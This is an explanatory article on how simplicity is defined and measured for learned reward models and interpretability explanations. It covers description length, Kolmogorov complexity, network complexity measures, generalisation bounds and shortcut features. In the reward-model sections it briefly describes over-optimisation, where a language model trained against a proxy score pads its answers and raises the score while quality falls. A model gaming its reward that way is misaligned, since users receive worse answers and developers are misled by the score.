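# Defining and measuring simplicity in learned reward models and interpretability explanations

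## What does it mean for a reward model or an explanation to be simple?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of behaviour, usually a language model's answer, and returns a number that should track how much people would like it. A mechanistic explanation describes how a network produces its outputs in terms of its internal parts and what each part causes. Many reward models fit the same human judgements, and many explanations fit the same measurements of a network, so researchers in both areas need some basis for choosing one. They often use simplicity. Most precise definitions of simplicity come from information theory, which measures it in bits.

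### Reward models

People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good, but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Reward models are trained on such comparisons, called preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one a judge preferred. The judge may be a member of the public, but labels also come from expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checks, and the choice of source limits which distinctions the reward model can learn (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

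To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In the usual construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the label the judge chose.

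The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding five points to every response's score changes nothing, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both responses answer the same prompt and the amount cancels. So even unlimited preference data would fit many reward functions equally well, some of them far more complicated to write down than others.

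A trained reward model has two main uses. A developer can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. In both cases, the score is a proxy for what people want. Lambert warns that training against it is prone to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. He also lists a bias towards long answers as a known problem with the method.

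### Mechanistic explanations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes two phases that usually make up work on mechanistic explanations. Researchers first look for the smallest part of the network responsible for some behaviour, then interpret what that part does. For a reward model, the result might be a claim such as "these few units count the words in the response, and this connection raises the score in proportion".

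Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that an explanation of a neural network concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that could fail. A probability table that happens to match the network's outputs would not meet these requirements.

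Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. In the stricter sense, the explanation must match the internal steps as well as the outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this is hard to measure because it requires comparing the explanation with the network's true reasoning process, which nobody knows for a complex model. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, most often by ablation. They remove part of the network, or replace its activity with an average or with activity from another input, and see whether the output changes. If the word-counting claim above is right, scores should no longer rise with length once those units are ablated. If scores still rise, either the claim is wrong or another part of the network does the same thing.

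More than one explanation can pass such tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model.

### The function, the parameters and the account

When someone calls a reward model simple, they may be referring to the function it computes (the mapping from responses to scores), the parameters (the stored numbers that implement the mapping), or the explanation a person gives of the model. A model can easily be simple in one of these senses but not in another.

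A network with a billion weights can still compute a very simple function, such as a score that depends only on the number of words in the response. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that trained networks often compress well, so their real complexity can be far lower than their parameter count suggests. A low parameter count doesn't show that a network is simple either. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) observes that a single weight of high enough precision could in principle store an entire body of text.

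The simplicity of an explanation is separate from the simplicity of the network it describes. "It rewards length" may be short because the network is simple or because the person left out everything else the network does. A short explanation is evidence about the network only to the extent that the explanation is faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity for explanations: the number of entities the explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They add that these measures may rank the same explanations differently.

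### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language or code. In this framework, regularity is whatever makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third is irregular but has four times as many 0s as 1s, and a code that exploits this imbalance shortens it to roughly 7,200 bits.

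Short descriptions are scarce. There are only so many short strings of bits, so a code that gives some objects short names must give others long ones. Samuel Morse worked on this basis when he gave "e", the commonest letter in English, a single dot, as Gallistel, in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, recalls. The exact relation between the length L of an object's code word and a probability P is

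L = −log₂ P, or equivalently P = 2^(−L)

An object with a 3-bit name can be treated as having a probability of 1/8. Every probability distribution yields a code, up to rounding, and every code that a receiver can decode without separators yields a distribution. If the objects are hypotheses, the distribution is a prior, which gives the weight of each hypothesis before any data come in. Calling a hypothesis simple is therefore equivalent to giving it a high prior probability. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of complexity on this equivalence. It allows any scoring of predictors for which the values 2^(−L), where L is a predictor's score, sum to at most 1 over all predictors.

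So far this measures a hypothesis alone, and the shortest hypothesis is usually useless. The two-part code brings in the data. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both hold the same 1,000 prompts with their pairs of responses. Only the sender knows the labels. The sender first transmits a rule H, and then transmits whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the labels D with the rule's help. The total cost is

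L(H) + L(D|H)

and the minimum description length principle is to choose the H that makes the total smallest. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, spell out why both terms have to be there. Minimising L(H) alone yields a vacuous rule that fits nothing well, and minimising L(D|H) alone yields a rule that memorises the accidents of the sample.

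L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), which for preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry loss with the logarithm taken to base 2. Ordinary reward-model training therefore already minimises the second part of the two-part code, but it does not explicitly penalise the first part, L(H).

### The shortest program

Every description length so far depends on a code that somebody chose. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to choose the most general code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts, and that of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any pattern that a computer could exploit can shorten the program, whether it is a repetition, an arithmetical law or the digits of π.

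No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. Someone could then wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds N bits. The wrapped program consists of the original code, a short loop and the number N, which takes only about log₂ N bits to write. For large enough N, the whole program is shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Shaw and colleagues trace the obstacle to the halting problem, because finding the shortest program requires knowing which candidates ever stop running, and no procedure can decide that for all of them. One can instead cap the running time and memory and search under the cap. Raising the cap brings the estimate down towards the true value, but there is no way to tell how far above it the estimate still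 is.

The other difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A string may have a shorter program in Python than in C. By the invariance theorem, a string's complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, however long the string is. This is because a program in one language can run in the other with an interpreter in front of it, so the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter. It hardly matters for very long data, but Grünwald warns that with small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

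Practical methods use a restricted language in which the shortest description is computable, though they miss some regularities as a result. Grünwald argues that −log₂ P(D|H) is the only reasonable choice for L(D|H), since other choices can lead to the wrong hypothesis even with unlimited data. No comparable argument determines L(H) when the sample is small, so it remains open to choice. Grünwald does insist on fixing the code before looking at the data, because afterwards anyone can devise a language that describes the observed data, or a favourite reward model, in a single bit.

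### Two rules for the same preference pairs

Suppose the rule "the longer answer wins" takes 10 bits to state and gets 30% of preference pairs wrong. A richer rule, based on accuracy and tone as well as length, takes 200 bits and gets 15% wrong.

Using the length rule, the receiver gives probability 0.7 to the longer answer. Each label that follows the rule then takes −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits, to encode, and each exception takes −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits. The average is 0.881 bits per pair. With the richer rule, labels that follow it take 0.23 bits and exceptions take 2.74, for an average of 0.610. With no rule, every label takes one bit.

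| Preference pairs | No rule | "The longer answer wins" | Richer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 10 + 88 = 98 bits | 200 + 61 = 261 bits |
| 700 | 700 bits | 10 + 617 = 627 bits | 200 + 427 = 627 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10 + 881 = 891 bits | 200 + 610 = 810 bits |

At 100 pairs the length rule gives the shortest message, though it saves only 2 bits over sending the labels one by one. The richer rule is worse than no rule until there are about 513 pairs, but at 1,000 pairs it is clearly the best of the three. It takes 190 more bits to state than the length rule and saves 0.881 − 0.610 = 0.271 bits a pair, so it overtakes the length rule at 190 / 0.271, or about 700 pairs. In terms of priors, the length rule starts with odds of 2^190 to 1 over the richer rule, and each pair lowers the log odds by 0.27 bits on average.

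Strictly, the sender must also transmit each rule's error rate. Stating the number of errors takes about 10 bits at 1,000 pairs, but this adds the same length to both rules' messages, so the preference still switches from one rule to the other at the same point.

The number of pairs at which the preferred rule switches depends on the language used to encode the rules. If the designers of the code include a short name for factual accuracy, the richer rule takes 40 bits instead of 200 and becomes preferable to the length rule at about 110 pairs. A developer with 300 pairs would then choose the richer rule instead of the length rule, even though the pairs and the error rates are the same as before.

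### Why researchers want simplicity

The oldest reason to prefer simple rules is generalisation. A rule with a short description is unlikely to fit many examples by coincidence, because there are few short rules and each had many chances to fail. Yang and colleagues state the standard guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the shortest rule that fits all n random examples has an error rate of at most (0.69 L + 3) / n on new examples of the same kind, where L is the rule's length in bits. For a 200-bit rule and 10,000 examples, that comes to 1.4%. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of input, on which the shortest rule may be a shortcut that fails. The argument also does not require the world to be simple. Grünwald defends the preference for simplicity as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the reading that simple models are more likely to be true.

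Simplicity also makes a reward model easier to check. Anyone who reads the rule "the longer answer wins" can see that a language model trained on it will pad its answers, which nobody could see by reading a billion weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link compression to comprehension for explanations too, since a good explanation condenses many observations using the regularities behind them. But compression doesn't guarantee comprehension, because the shortest program for something can be very hard to read.

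Simplicity is also needed to break ties. When several candidates fit the evidence equally well, as the two inconsistent mechanisms did, the evidence gives no reason to prefer any of them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi put simplicity among the most important virtues for deciding. They take such virtues to be reliable indicators of truth, which Grünwald declines to claim for short models. The disagreement matters more for explanations than for reward models. A reward model that predicts preferences well has done much of its job, at least on familiar inputs, whichever rule it uses inside. An explanation has to describe the mechanism a particular network uses, and training may have left that network with a roundabout mechanism where a shorter one would have served. So when two explanations tie, there is reason to look for an ablation on which they disagree before comparing their lengths in bits.

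## How can the complexity of a trained network be measured?

The two-part code requires a length L(H) for the hypothesis. For a reward model, the hypothesis is a trained network, often with billions of weights. Researchers have tried to measure its complexity by counting the stored numbers, examining what else the same architecture could have learnt, encoding the training run, and testing how far the weights can move before the loss rises. These methods can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

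### Parameter count

The easiest measure to compute is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one. Yang and colleagues accept this product as a description length because the stored file determines the network. A reward model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each comes to 112 billion bits, while sending one million preference labels without a model takes one million bits. By this measure, no reward model this large could shorten the description of those labels, whatever it had learnt.

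*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the same mismatch for image classifiers. CIFAR10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and encoding its 50,000 training labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. Encoding a network with one million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many.

The parameter count also doesn't distinguish a network that has learnt a rule from one that has memorised its data. As Blier and Ollivier recall, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image-classification networks can reach 100% accuracy on training pictures with random labels. Random labels contain no rule, so the networks must have stored them. The same architecture classifies new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. Both networks have the same number of parameters, so the count can't explain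 why only one generalises.

### Norms and rank

A norm measures the size of the weights. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the usual L2 penalty adds up their squares. Computing either one takes a single pass through the weights, and developers can add it to the training loss as a penalty.

The sum of squared weights depends on how the network stores its function. For example, a unit might pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones, with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. If the incoming weight is multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weight is divided by 10, the two changes cancel and the network's output stays the same for every input, but the sum rises from 2 to 100.01.

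Small weights can also hold a lot of information. Abudy and colleagues compare the weight 0.1 (1/10) with 0.02234 (1117/50,000), which is smaller but takes much longer to write as a fraction. They took small recurrent networks that solved formal-language tasks exactly and let a genetic search alter them under different penalties. For matching parentheses, the exact network takes 113 bits to describe. The search with a description-length penalty ended at 113 bits, with a test loss 0.1% above the optimum. With an L1 penalty it ended at 753 bits and 7.5% above the optimum, and with L2 at 1,140 bits and 10.7% above. When the search could change only the weights and not the architecture, the L1 and L2 test losses were 1.1% and 1.2% above the optimum, which suggests that most of the excess loss came from extra units and connections. However, the description-length penalty isn't differentiable,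 so gradient descent can't minimise it, and genetic search is hardly practical for billions of weights.

Rank counts the independent directions in a weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but if its rank is 16, it can be reproduced exactly from two thin matrices that hold 131,072 numbers in total. The rescaling above doesn't change rank, because multiplying a row or column by a non-zero number creates no new direction. Trained matrices are rarely exactly low-rank, so whoever measures rank has to choose how small a direction must be to be ignored. High rank also isn't good evidence of complexity. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of parameters that starts from random values and trains on only a few examples. This network must have a short description, because the random seed and those examples are enough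 to rebuild it, but its matrices are typically neither sparse nor low-rank.

A related measure counts only the numbers needed to specify what fine-tuning changes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model with 335 million parameters by adjusting only 200 numbers and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Most reward models start as language models, so if sender and receiver already share the language model, the reward model might take few extra numbers to specify. That short description leaves out everything the reward model inherits, including any odd associations from the original training text.

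### Capacity

Capacity is a property of a class of functions, such as all the functions one architecture can compute with different weights. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class contains the rules "good if longer than t words" for every t. For any single response, some rule labels it good and another labels it bad. But no rule labels a short response good and a longer one bad, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

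Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, we replace the real labels with fair coin tosses, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and score the agreement from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). We then average the score over many rounds of tosses. With two responses of different lengths, the length rules can match three of the four possible outcomes perfectly and score 0 on the other, so the average is 0.75. With 1,000 responses, it falls to about 0.05, so a length rule that fits 1,000 real labels well has almost certainly found a real pattern. For a finite class, Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the logarithm of the number of functions, which increases by only about 20 bits when the class becomes a million times larger.

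Low capacity guarantees that performance on the training data roughly carries over to new data of the same kind. This guarantee is of little use for large networks, as the random-label result shows. If an architecture can fit any labels on the training inputs, its Rademacher complexity on those inputs is close to 1, and the guarantee is consistent with any error rate on new data. Capacity also depends only on the architecture and the inputs, so it is the same whether a network was trained on real or random labels. Exact capacity is infeasible to compute for large networks, so theorists use upper bounds, which make the guarantee even looser.

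Too much capacity can visibly harm a small network. Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, studied a network that stores patterns in memory slots and returns the stored pattern closest to its input. They trained it on noisy 9-by-9 images of digits. The network memorised the noisy images when it had one slot per training image, but stored patterns close to the clean digits when it had one slot per digit. Minimising description length usually led to the right number of slots without setting it in advance. Counting slots is a workable measure of complexity here because each slot is either in use or absent. In a large network, most parameters have some non-zero value, so counting them doesn't show how much information they hold.

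### Codes for the weights

The size of a compressed version of a network that produces nearly the same outputs is an upper bound on the network's description length. Pruning sets some weights to zero and stores the rest. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values. With 16 values, each weight needs 4 bits. Both methods work on a trained network and take little compute compared with training. Qiu and colleagues report that the best quantisation methods reach 4 bits per parameter or fewer with a minor loss of performance.

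At 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 28 billion bits instead of 112 billion. This is still useless for a generalisation guarantee. The guarantee for short rules that fit every example has a counterpart for networks that make some errors, which Qiu and colleagues use. With the same 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error rate by at most

√((0.69 L + 3) / 2n)

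where L is now the length of the network's code. With n = 100,000 preference pairs, a 1,000-bit description gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. A 28-billion-bit description gives a margin far above 100%. Further rounding can't rescue the bound, because even one bit per parameter leaves 7 billion bits.

The variational code drops the requirement that every weight have an exact value. It represents each weight by a probability distribution, so a weight that can vary widely without affecting the loss takes few bits. Its length is

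KL(β‖α) + the expected loss in bits under β

where α is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from α. Blier and Ollivier used this code to revisit the random labels. They trained a small network on handwritten digits to minimise the variational length. With the true labels, the total fell below the cost of sending the labels with no model, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the no-model cost and the weights held no information. So this measure does separate learning from memorising, which parameter counts and capacity could not do.

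The variational code still depends on the choice of α, which Shaw and colleagues call seemingly arbitrary. It also assigns long codes to good networks. On CIFAR10, the best variational code that Blier and Ollivier found took 89,000 bits, and the network behind it classified pictures much less accurately than ordinary training would have allowed.

### Codes for the training run

The receiver can also rebuild a network by repeating its training. The prequential code works this way. Sender and receiver begin with the same initial network and the same training recipe, including the random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the probabilities that the initial network gives them. The receiver decodes the batch, both sides train on it, and both now hold the same slightly better network, which they use for the second batch. By the end the receiver has all the labels and the trained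 network, although the sender never sent a weight. The total length is

L_preq = Σₜ −log₂ Pₜ₋₁(Dₜ)

where Dₜ is batch t and Pₜ₋₁ is the network after training on all earlier batches. This is the sum of the losses on each new batch, in bits, measured before the network trains on it.

Suppose a reward model trains on five batches of 1,000 preference pairs, and its losses before each batch are 1.00, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65 bits per pair. The prequential length is 3,800 bits, compared with 5,000 bits with no model. Encoding all the labels at the final loss would take 5,000 × 0.65 = 3,250 bits. Subtracting this from the prequential length leaves 550 bits, an estimate of how much of that length describes the reward model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area between the loss curve and its final level.

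The codes are much shorter than the alternatives. Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR10 labels to 45,300 bits, about half the variational length, with a network that was 93.3% accurate. For handwritten digits they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. When each example appears only once in training, the training run already produces the losses needed to compute the code length. Otherwise, computing it requires retraining the network on growing portions of the data, usually in large blocks to reduce computation.

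The prequential length depends on how fast the network learns as well as what it finally computes, so a network that learns a simple rule slowly gets a long code. Label noise also adds length. If judges disagree so often that even a perfect predictor needs 0.8 bits per label, a million labels add 800,000 bits that carry no information about the reward model. Subtracting the final loss removes most of these bits, but the result is only an estimate, because both quantities are upper bounds on the true lengths and their difference can be too high or too low.

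Qiu and colleagues designed the requential code to avoid encoding this noise. A student network generates candidate training samples from its own distribution, and a teacher network trained on real data selects among them. The receiver can regenerate the candidates from a shared seed, so the sender only transmits the index of each selected sample. Each index takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two networks agree. For text and image models with 100 million parameters, the code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than with the prequential code.

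The requential code also reverses the ranking by parameter count. Among models that reached the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues caution that this is partly because larger models use more computation for encoding and decoding. Measuring the code takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. It can only get longer during training, so it includes information that the network has since forgotten. The method is designed for models that generate data. A reward model doesn't generate responses, but it assigns probabilities to labels, so a version in which the student proposes labels seems possible.

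### Epiplexity

The same codes can measure how much there is to learn in a dataset. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the randomness that remains for this observer. It is a two-part code with a time limit.

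The time limit changes what counts as random. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer with limited time and no seed can't predict that output, so under the time limit it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 updates under three rules that take about the same number of bits to write down. Under rule 15, the models quickly learnt to predict the state perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which means high entropy and low epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models picked up partial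 regularities, and epiplexity was high.

More computation can also make data look simpler. In a second experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with the compute budget, then dropped abruptly once the models had enough compute to simulate the updates step by step. With less compute, the best predictions they could make required a longer program with many special-purpose regularities.

Nobody can search all programs, so in practice Finzi and colleagues train networks within the budget and use the prequential or requential length of the best one. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two rank datasets similarly. Preference data would call for the conditional version, which takes the prompts and responses as given and measures the structure in the labels. This would measure how much structure a learner could extract from the labels with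 a given budget, though a particular reward model might have extracted less, or something different.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the learned structure is useful for a given purpose. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board placed before the moves, which raised epiplexity compared with the usual order. These models were better than those trained on the usual order at judging who was ahead in a position, but about equal at solving chess puzzles. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on Zhang and Levin's differentiable approximation of epiplexity, likewise finds that how well an observer can predict a representation may differ from how well a later learner can use it.

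### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights of a trained network need to be set. For example, a model might have a single parameter w between −1 and 1, with its lowest loss at w = 0. If the loss is w², the values of w with loss below ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. Picking out the first interval takes log₂(2/0.02), or about 6.6 bits, while the second takes half as many, about 3.3, even though both models have one parameter.

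The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the local learning coefficients, usually written λ. For a network with many weights, the volume of the region with excess loss below ε behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε becomes small, where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters much less than λ. In classical statistical models every parameter affects the predictions in its own way, and λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect, so λ can be far smaller. Curvature can't replace it as a measure. The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is 0, the same as for a parameter that does nothing at all, whose coefficient is 0.

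Urdshals and colleagues prove that the coefficient fits into the two-part code. With n examples, it makes sense to state the weights to a tolerance of about 1/n, and there is a code whose excess length over the ideal grows as λ log n. The total code length for a solution is then about n × loss + λ log n, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate, as it did with the length rule and the richer rule. Suppose one setting of a reward model's weights has loss 0.65 and λ = 10, and another has loss 0.55 and λ = 100, with losses and logarithms in natural units. The first has the shorter total length up to about 8,100 pairs, after which the second does.

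No one can compute the volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. The usual estimator takes many small random steps around the trained weights, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point, and records how far the average loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Here β sets how strongly low loss attracts the steps. For the loss w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), which gives the correct value of 1/2. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ). Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor to compute one estimate for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

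They then compared the coefficient with compressibility in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values and found the smallest number that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with larger coefficients needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted this relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

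This is good evidence that the two quantities move together, but it is weaker than the R² suggests. Both rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so part of the fit may come from a shared trend. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fits use the number of values itself. Other kinds of compression gave more mixed results. Replacing matrices with low-rank versions mostly gave the expected pattern, except late in training for the largest model, and removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare.

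The estimates are doubtful as absolute numbers. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic, and they change with the choice of β. Comparing checkpoints of one model under the same settings is safer than comparing different models. The theory also doesn't yet account for what fine-tuning adds to a model, and most reward models are made by fine-tuning.

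### Comparing the measures

A re-parameterisation changes the stored weights but not the function, as when the unit's incoming weight grew tenfold and its outgoing weight shrank to match. The exact local learning coefficient stays the same under any re-parameterisation that is smooth and has a smooth inverse, because such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent. Its estimate can change, because the pull towards the starting point depends on distances between weights. Epiplexity doesn't refer to weights. Rescaling the network after training doesn't change the prequential length of the finished run, but rescaling it before training can change the run.

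Researchers have varied the parameter counts of reward models in experiments on over-optimisation. The other measures have been tested less, and the studies discussed here did not apply them to reward models. Blier and Ollivier worked with image classifiers, Abudy and colleagues with small recurrent and memory networks, and Qiu, Finzi, Urdshals and their colleagues with models that predict text, images or other sequences.

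| Measure | What it needs | Survives re-parameterisation? | Applied to reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count × bits | The architecture | Yes, if the architecture stays the same | Yes, in experiments on model size |
| Norm | The weights | No | Not by Abudy and colleagues |
| Rank | The weights and a cut-off | Exact rank survives rescaling of units | Not by Urdshals and colleagues |
| Capacity | The class of functions, and for Rademacher complexity the inputs | Yes | Not by Yang and colleagues |
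| Quantised or pruned length | The weights and data to check the loss | No, rounding errors can change | Not by Blier and Ollivier or Urdshals and colleagues |
| Prequential length | The loss on each batch before training on it | Yes after training, not always before | Not by Blier and Ollivier |
| Epiplexity | A dataset, a computing budget and many training runs | Yes, though estimates depend on the training setup | Not by Finzi and colleagues |
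| Local learning coefficient | The weights, training data and repeated sampling | Yes for smooth changes, though the estimate can shift | Not by Urdshals and colleagues |

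## Does the simplest function that fits the data generalise as intended?

A short rule that fits its training examples usually does about as well on new examples of the same kind. But it can fail on other kinds of input, and it can fit the labels by tracking something the developer didn't intend the labels to measure.

### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. The Occam bound is a theorem in the same spirit. Someone fixes a code that gives every hypothesis a length in bits, and then draws n examples independently from a single source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

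true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where L is the length of the hypothesis and the true error is its error rate over everything the source could produce. Setting δ to 0.05 gives the 95% version that Qiu and colleagues used for compressed networks.

With 100,000 preference pairs, the margin over the training error is about 0.06 for a 1,000-bit rule and about 0.19 for a 10,000-bit rule. The developer would need a million pairs to bring the longer rule's margin down to 0.06.

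Yang and colleagues prove the version for rules that fit every example, and nearly the same argument works here. A single hypothesis's training error is an average of independent observations, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it understates the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). We choose ε separately for each hypothesis so that this bound equals δ × 2^(−L). The values 2^(−L) sum to at most 1 over the code, so the chance that any hypothesis's training error understates its true error by more than its ε is at most δ. Solving for ε gives the square root.

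In this proof, L only determines how much of the permitted failure probability δ each hypothesis receives, so a hypothesis with a short name need not be simple in any other sense. A developer who gave a billion-weight network a 1-bit name before seeing any data would get a very tight bound for it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) similarly point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small class of complicated models has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity, apart from a choice of encoding, to good generalisation.

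The bound also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. Reinforcement learning changes the answers a language model gives, so the bound does not guarantee that a reward model trained on the old answers will be accurate on the new ones.

### Networks that fit every label

Large networks often match every training label and still predict new labels well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. The Occam bound can't explain this when the labels are noisy. If chance errors flip a quarter of all preference labels, even the best possible predictor gets a quarter of new labels wrong. A reward model that matches every training label then has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.25, so no valid bound on the difference can fall below 0.25, however many pairs the developer collects. With 100,000 pairs, the bound for rules that fit every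 example implies that such a reward model almost certainly takes at least 36,000 bits to describe.

Benign interpolation is usually explained by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple functions among all those that fit the data. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear regression. When there are at least as many parameters as examples, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Their experiments on deep networks gave evidence that something other than the standard methods of preventing overfitting was responsible for the networks' generalisation. With weight decay, dropout and data augmentation switched off, the networks still classified new pictures almost as well.

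Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation, which is based on the norm or smoothness of one particular function, must also assume that functions of this kind suit the problem. The classical theorems don't need that assumption. They connect generalisation to the capacity of a class of functions, and they hold whether or not the world is simple. Calling the functions "simple" makes the assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, but nobody has proved the assumption.

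### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A classifier that separates water birds from land birds can use the bird or the background. Water in the background is easy to detect and usually gives the right answer, but a classifier that relies on it will misclassify a duck on a lawn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which feature a network will learn to use. As with the two rules for preference pairs, the code predicts the shorter model when there are few examples and the more predictive one when there are many, although the most predictive model may not be the one people want.

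They tested this on images of handwritten digits, training a network to decide whether each digit was 5 or more. The images came from two environments. In one, digits labelled "5 or more" were red and the rest were green, and in the other the colours were swapped. Some experiments also added a watermark along the right edge, chosen from a set of random patterns specific to the environment. The digit's shape is the robust feature because it means the same thing in both environments. Colour is a spurious feature because its meaning changes between them, but the network can use the watermark to identify the environment and so infer the label from the colour.

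In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment and none had a watermark. Colour alone therefore predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

In another experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Colour followed the flipped labels, so colour and watermark together determined the label exactly, but a network had to learn 100 patterns to use them. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the networks switched from shape to the watermark, a solution that would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

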